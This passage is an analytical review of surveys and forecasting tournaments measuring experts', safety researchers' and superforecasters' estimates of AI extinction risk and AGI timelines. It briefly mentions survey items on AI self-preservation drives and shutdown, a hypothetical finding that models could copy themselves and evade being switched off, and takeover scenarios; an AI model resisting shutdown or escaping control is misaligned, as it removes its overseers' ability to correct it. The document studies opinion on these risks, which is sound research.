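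The number of MIRI staff accounts for a good part of the gap in means. The 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked had a mean of about 37%. If only one in 43 of them had been from MIRI, as in the other survey, the mean would have been:

(1/43 × 80) + (42/43 × 28) ≈ 29%

That accounts for more than half of the gap between 37% and 23%. It explains much less of the difference in medians, because people from other named organisations still had a median of 26%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. Leaving OpenAI off the list doesn't seem to explain the rest either, since OpenAI staff who answered Bensinger's survey had a mean of 21%, slightly below the mean in the survey that did not invite them.

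The remaining differences between the lists could still have affected the results. Many of the organisations that only Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted were small or did not focus mainly on advanced AI. Bensinger suspected that their filter had let in more people who had carefully worked out an estimate but specialised in another field, such as biosecurity, and that his own had let in more people who did technical work and seldom made forecasts.

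The answer format probably also contributed. Bensinger let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents could easily take this as a hint that low answers were normal. One researcher who seems to have taken that survey later recalled feeling odd about choosing 65% while expecting reputable colleagues to choose 10%.

Two surveys of what looks like the same small community, taken nine months apart, produced medians of 10% and 30%. The surveys differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Anyone describing what "AI safety researchers" believe therefore needs to name the organisations the respondents came from.

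### The Summit on Existential Security

The most recent figures come from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The organisers did not report how many people they had asked, so the response rate is unknown.

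Respondents' median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer in the published sample was 5%, which was the median in 2023 among researchers who publish at large AI conferences.

Respondents meant different things by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and not necessarily bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survived. The median might have been quite different for extinction alone.

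The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of this, and no answer was later than 2045. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Even people who agreed that AGI was less than a decade away disagreed considerably about how dangerous it would be.

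One reader of the results objected that the way attendees were selected made the risk estimates too high and the predicted AGI dates too early. People who think AGI is very far off have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. People who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased software, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

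The objection is right about who was missing, but whether those people belong in the target population depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, someone who studies discrimination by hiring software is a safety researcher, and the summit left out a large part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. If the field consists only of people who work on catastrophic risks, the coverage error is smaller, but high concern is then almost a requirement for belonging to the field.

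Other critics thought the summit was selective even among people who worry about extinction, with too many guests from one circle close to effective altruism and too few from MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning or Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of the supposedly missing schools of thought were decently represented. This selection doesn't clearly inflate the results, because people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have given higher probabilities than the average guest.

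The increase from 10% in 2020 to 25% at the summit also doesn't prove that safety researchers have become more worried. The 2020 survey sampled staff at a list of organisations and gave them a list of answers, most of them at the low end. The summit selected leaders, and its survey asked explicitly about disempowerment without using such a list of answers. Opinion may well have shifted as AI improved, but nobody has asked the same group the same question twice.

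### Field's comparison of three groups

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in January 2025, put the same questions to safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Respondents needed either a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning.

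Most of the people invited to the survey had published at the NeurIPS conference, about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and roughly 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow and carried out the project. A difference between their views and those of the academics could therefore reflect the views of one fellowship as well as those of safety researchers in general.

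The safety group was also tiny. The paper reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% in AI safety and 8.1% elsewhere. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. The safety group's average answers are all consistent with only seven people.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages for six of them.

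| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
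| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Even with seven people, chance is unlikely to explain the 1.7-point gap on whether the risks are overstated. The gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, assuming answers varied as much within each group as they did overall. The gap on self-preservation drives is smaller than its standard error, so the groups may not differ on that question.

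Academics and people in industry gave similar answers throughout, and neither group dismissed the subject. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, apparently because they thought the danger was exaggerated but still worth attention.

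Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Opinions in industry were more varied, and no group was close to unanimous. The paper says that "36" industry respondents preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five people, because only about 14 respondents worked in industry.

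People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field describes two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and finds that the beliefs within each tend to go together.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Field argues that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from the safety literature and four from machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each safety idea or had only heard of it.

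| Concept | Meaning | Share with little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

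The paper's abstract exaggerates this ignorance by saying that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. The survey also found that 43% of the experts knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, the standard machine learning idea of training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data.

People who knew the safety ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought humans could always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. ESPAI likewise found slightly higher extinction estimates among people who had thought a lot about the subject. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion, though Field describes the link between familiarity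 and concern as strong. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

Much of even this weak correlation could come from the handful of safety researchers, who were recruited from a safety fellowship and would be expected to know its vocabulary. If a group makes up a share p of the sample and differs from the rest by Δx in familiarity and Δy in opinion, it produces a correlation of:

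r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy / (σx × σy)

Here σx and σy are the standard deviations of familiarity and opinion, and the formula assumes no correlation within either group. The safety researchers were about 9% of the sample and scored 1.7 points lower than academics on whether the risks were overstated. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence on the five-step scale, and σx was 1.3, which would fit the published percentages, then the formula gives a correlation of about −0.19 with the published σy of 1.19. Most of the reported correlation could then appear even if familiarity made no difference to opinion among academics and engineers. Field's published correlations cover the whole sample, so they do not rule this out.

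Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the argument behind it. Instrumental convergence implies that advanced AI will tend to preserve itself. In the survey, 51% of respondents expected such drives to emerge, but only 21% knew the term reasonably well, so many must have reached the idea without the label. Knowing the terms may also be a sign that someone belongs to the AI safety community. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes research on how that community develops its shared beliefs through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Someone could pick up both the vocabulary and the concern there, or join because they were already concerned.

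One part of the study was an experiment that could show whether reading a warning changes respondents' opinions. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. Three of the texts warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on respondents' opinions.

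This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and a researcher who doubts that AI could escape human control is unlikely to abandon that view over a few paragraphs, however good the argument is.

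### Evidence from longer conversations

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and the arguments for worrying about it. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, so they had not chosen careers in AI safety. Of those who answered a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Field later drew the nine survey statements from 42 of the interviews.

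The interviews provide better evidence than the short readings did that exposure to the arguments can change researchers' minds, though "a lasting effect" could be in either direction. There was no comparison group, and respondents may have wanted to please an interviewer they had met. People who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, but, again, their sympathy may have led them to the topic rather than the other way around.

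The interviews also give some reason to doubt that concern reflects a poor understanding of machine learning. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Field, however, found that concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning concepts. Neither finding is firm, and the interview analysis tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests.

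*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey at a 2026 Harvard talk, reports the opposite of Field's result. Attendees who were more familiar with the arguments tended to give lower risk estimates after the talk, with a correlation of −0.25. Nearly all the attendees were already worried, so the result is evidence about newcomers drawn to the subject but not about sceptics.

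### How much selection would be enough

Self-selection would not have to be extreme to produce most of the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers. In 2023, 41% of the AI authors whom ESPAI asked about the next 100 years gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. At the 2026 summit at least 75% did, because the lower quartile was 14%. Suppose that nobody's opinion changes after joining the field, and that people who give at least 10% are k times as likely to join as everyone else. Then:

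k = (0.75 / 0.25) / (0.41 / 0.59) ≈ 4.3

A fourfold difference is easy to believe, because someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to build a career around it. The ratio would have to be higher if more than 75% of the guests gave at least 10%, and higher still to explain why nobody answered below 5%. Even a tenfold difference would be plausible for such an unusual career choice. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about the early dates that AGI researchers give.

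The calculation shows that selection could be enough, but learning may also have an effect. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey includes rare evidence of how opinions change inside the field. They asked about a scenario in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and 69% of respondents said they now considered it less likely than in their first year of safety or governance work. So most were not simply holding on to the fear that was prominent when they joined. But they were relying on memory, and they may have come to see other dangers as more likely instead of lowering their estimate of the total risk.

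Some critics add that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. By the same reasoning, AI developers would understate the risk, so the argument can't settle who is right. It also fits poorly with how people at the 2026 summit wanted the community's resources spent. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and when asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research. By contrast, 43 of the 59 supported putting more into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The summit's agenda and reading material had promoted that cause, and some attendees saw them before answering, so these preferences may partly reflect the organisers' emphasis.

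## AI experts compared with forecasters, economists and specialists in other risks

When surveys of different groups disagree, they have usually used different questions as well. A few projects avoid this problem by recruiting several kinds of expert and giving them all the same questions. Two of these were run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and score predictions. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%. In the institute's monthly panel, which began in 2025, experts from different fields and superforecasters make broadly similar forecasts about AI's progress. Apparently, people can agree fairly well about what AI will be able to do and still disagree greatly about how dangerous it is.

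### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited experts by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds applied, and analysts chose 80 based on their publications and work history: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These totals are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question.

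The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. That probably raised their estimates. Other kinds of selection may have lowered the experts' median and raised the superforecasters'. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, said that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. He also suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

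Participants first gave private forecasts with their reasons. Next, they debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more the closer they got. It also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

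| Group | Number | Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 24 recruited | 2% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

The question counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The AI experts' median is lower than the 5% in ESPAI, but ESPAI's questions also covered severe disempowerment.

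These medians are imprecise because the groups were small and their answers varied enormously. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. For 29 AI experts, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and near certainty, so the interval would run from very roughly 0.6% to 15%. That range excludes the superforecasters' median but easily includes the other experts' medians.

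Specialists in nuclear weapons or pathogens have no special knowledge of AI, yet their median estimate of the risk from AI was close to the AI experts' and about five times the superforecasters'. The main divide therefore seems to have been between people who study catastrophic risks and generalist forecasters, not between people who know about AI and people who don't. Nuclear experts also put the risk of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as superforecasters did. But experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to work from.

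Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers between risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

People with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts, gave lower risk estimates. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction was 0.24%, although there were only five of them. This is not a strong reason to trust the lower estimates, because the scores don't measure knowledge of AI. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. Anyone who holds an unusual view and assumes that others share it will score badly, even if the view is correct. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in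 *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

### What months of argument changed

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The final medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts' median fell. The ratio between the medians shrank much less, from 12 to about 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he did not put much weight on this change, since other things were happening in the news at the time. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

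Fatigue and the format of the debate may be part of the explanation. Participants argued in written comment threads. They had been taking part for months before experts and superforecasters met, and some later said they had run out of energy. Some exchanges were also unproductive. Karger recalled an expert who relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, and a superforecaster who answered that these were just one person's opinion. Karger and colleagues propose that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

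Differences over the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a second post on the tournament, Hadshar gives median dates for an advanced AI system of 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters, but only nine AI experts answered. Karger saw a bigger disagreement over economic growth, which he called a key mechanism behind the difference on risk. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, while superforecasters gave about 3%. But only five AI experts answered that question. When 23 answered it in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' figure.

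In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. As a group, the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%. The eleven concerned participants, mostly found through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, put it at about 25%. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. The two groups had hardly converged by the end, although Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well.

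The project also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. Participants' own expectations implied that the best candidate would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. This event was a finding by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. It would do little to close the gap because the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would move by less than one percentage point either way. They gave the finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That scenario therefore contributed 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01%, a tenth of their total estimate. If it did not happen, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

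The groups were surprisingly close on some questions. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group thought there was an 88% chance. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years that included extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous and how well societies cope with threats in general. These 22 people were picked for their views, so the percentages don't describe experts or superforecasters as a whole.

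### Can wording matter more than who answers?

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

The institute then asked these people again, this time showing them a list of known low probabilities, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and letting them answer in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million.

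The lower figures are not necessarily better. The list of rare events may have lowered people's answers, just as a percentage scale raises them. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, apparently to say that the risk was as small as the list allowed. Karger gives a similar example from an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

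Wording can therefore change laypeople's estimates by far more than the eightfold difference between the medians of experts and superforecasters. The experiment's implications for the tournament are less clear. All the groups there answered in the same format, so an effect that lowered everyone's estimates a thousandfold would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Wording could create the gap only if it affected the groups differently, for instance if AI experts wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely" and superforecasters wrote 0.01%. The groups' matching estimates for asteroids and other natural causes count against this, since the experts were willing to use tiny numbers there. But they had a historical record to base those estimates on, which they don't have for AI.

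As of September 2024, the institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to thinking about these probabilities, so the effect would probably be smaller. Even a far smaller effect could be important, because the gap between the two groups would vanish if a new format lowered the AI experts' median tenfold and left the superforecasters' median unchanged.

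### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. Its monthly surveys mostly cover AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects. The institute chose panelists for their standing in their fields.

| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, and other researchers |
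| Industry staff | 76 | 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 56 from other firms |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors and 14 others |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings, RAND and AI Now |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with accurate records in geopolitical tournaments |
| Public | about 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

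The panel's first three surveys gave little support to the common claims that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry are enthusiastic. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people appear in many of the comparisons. With about 70 people in a group, the tests would also often miss differences smaller than half a standard deviation, so moderate disagreements between fields may still exist.

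Only about a quarter of the industry group worked at the five leading companies, so the panel is a poor test of what staff at those companies believe. The companies' leaders publicly made far bolder predictions than the panel's medians.

An earlier survey by Walsh, in 2017, also found little difference between specialists in neighbouring fields. The median dates AI authors and robotics experts gave for HLMI were four years apart. Newspaper readers in the survey expected HLMI more than 20 years sooner than either group and thought more occupations were at risk of automation.

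LEAP's public sample differs from its experts in the opposite direction, expecting less progress in 71% of forecasts. Experts' views have shifted since 2017, but how each project recruited its laypeople probably matters too. People who read an article about AI and then fill in a survey are likely to find the technology exciting. Even a weighted sample can be unrepresentative. In spring 2026, 42% of LEAP's public sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's 2024 survey. The figures for experts were almost the same, at 57.5% and 56%. Public opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but people who regularly take part in forecasting research may also be more hopeful about technology than most Americans.

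### The 2026 survey on timelines

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong human professional at nearly all non-physical work tasks, for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

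The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. If one person held all the median views, they would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the date at about 2057 or 2058.

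In 2025, superforecasters expected AI to have less impact than experts did, but the gap has since narrowed. Both groups rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both years, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the same people answered twice, a change in the sample can't explain the rise, as it might in surveys that invite new people each time.

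### Criticism of LEAP's scenario question

One question in LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute originally reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours and household robots able to load a dishwasher. With no option for near-stagnation, respondents might have taken that much progress as the minimum.

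One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The author added that other LEAP questions covered a wider range, and that no single question could do everything. This addresses the charge that the options were incomplete, but only a test with different scenarios could settle whether they anchored respondents' answers. The slow scenario no longer looks demanding, at least on software, where AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

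The post's other objection was stronger. LEAP had not asked for the probability of each scenario. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it if it were not. The expected share is then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

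The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress only if all of them would choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and none would when it was not. If 80% would recognise rapid progress and 15% would choose "rapid" wrongly, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of only about 12%. Respondents might also have given the most likely share instead of an average, which would make their answers even harder to convert into probabilities. The author initially defended the use of probabilities, but the institute later rewrote the result as a prediction about panelists' choices.

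### How the forecasts have fared

A group's forecasts can be accurate even if the group doesn't represent AI researchers, so superforecasters could still have the best forecasts available. A perfect random sample of AI researchers would show what the field believes, but those beliefs could be badly wrong about the future. When two groups' estimates differ, the truth may also lie outside the range between them.

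The accuracy of the tournament's forecasts can be checked directly, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
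| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress exceeded both groups' forecasts on all four outcomes, and it exceeded the superforecasters' by more. The AI experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, the results would favour the AI experts by about 65 to 1, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. Both groups also underestimated spending. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, that experts had expected $65 million,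 and that both figures would prove too low.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on some climate questions. Climate specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also less accurate on the cost of green hydrogen. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but the faster forecasts happened to be more accurate only in AI.

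Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were much more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was still no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

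LEAP's forecasts are newer, but some are already out of date. In its 2026 survey, experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. By early May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two. The median forecasts for when AI would reach eight-hour tasks were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, which already looks far too late.

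In their wider review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have been resolved to judge how reliable the field's probabilities are. They also point out that tests of AI often become too easy within two years, which makes it harder to score longer-range forecasts.

### Why these results say little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. If people who had forecast AI progress well had also given consistently high or low estimates of extinction, there would be some reason to favour those estimates. Karger had expected a muddled result, because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had made rather similar forecasts for the next few years. With such similar forecasts, the outcomes can't show which group is more accurate.

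Extinction also depends on whether developers can control advanced AI, how widely people use it and how governments respond, and a mathematics test measures none of these. Still, the superforecasters' errors about AI progress are relevant to their risk estimates. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but by their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect AGI sooner should put the risk several times higher than they did in 2022. Their estimates would still be well below those of the experts, who would have to raise theirs too.

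Waiting will not settle the matter either. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI to 2100, and AI experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 99.62 / 97, or about 1.03 to 1, which is very weak.

Anyone who needs an estimate now therefore has to choose between groups without a good test of which is right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they may be wrong. Its conclusions about the value of faster science change a good deal depending on whether it uses the experts' figures or the superforecasters'. Karger recommends running such calculations with both sets of numbers. The disagreement doesn't matter for a decision if both sets lead to the same answer;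 otherwise, the conclusion should report the uncertainty.
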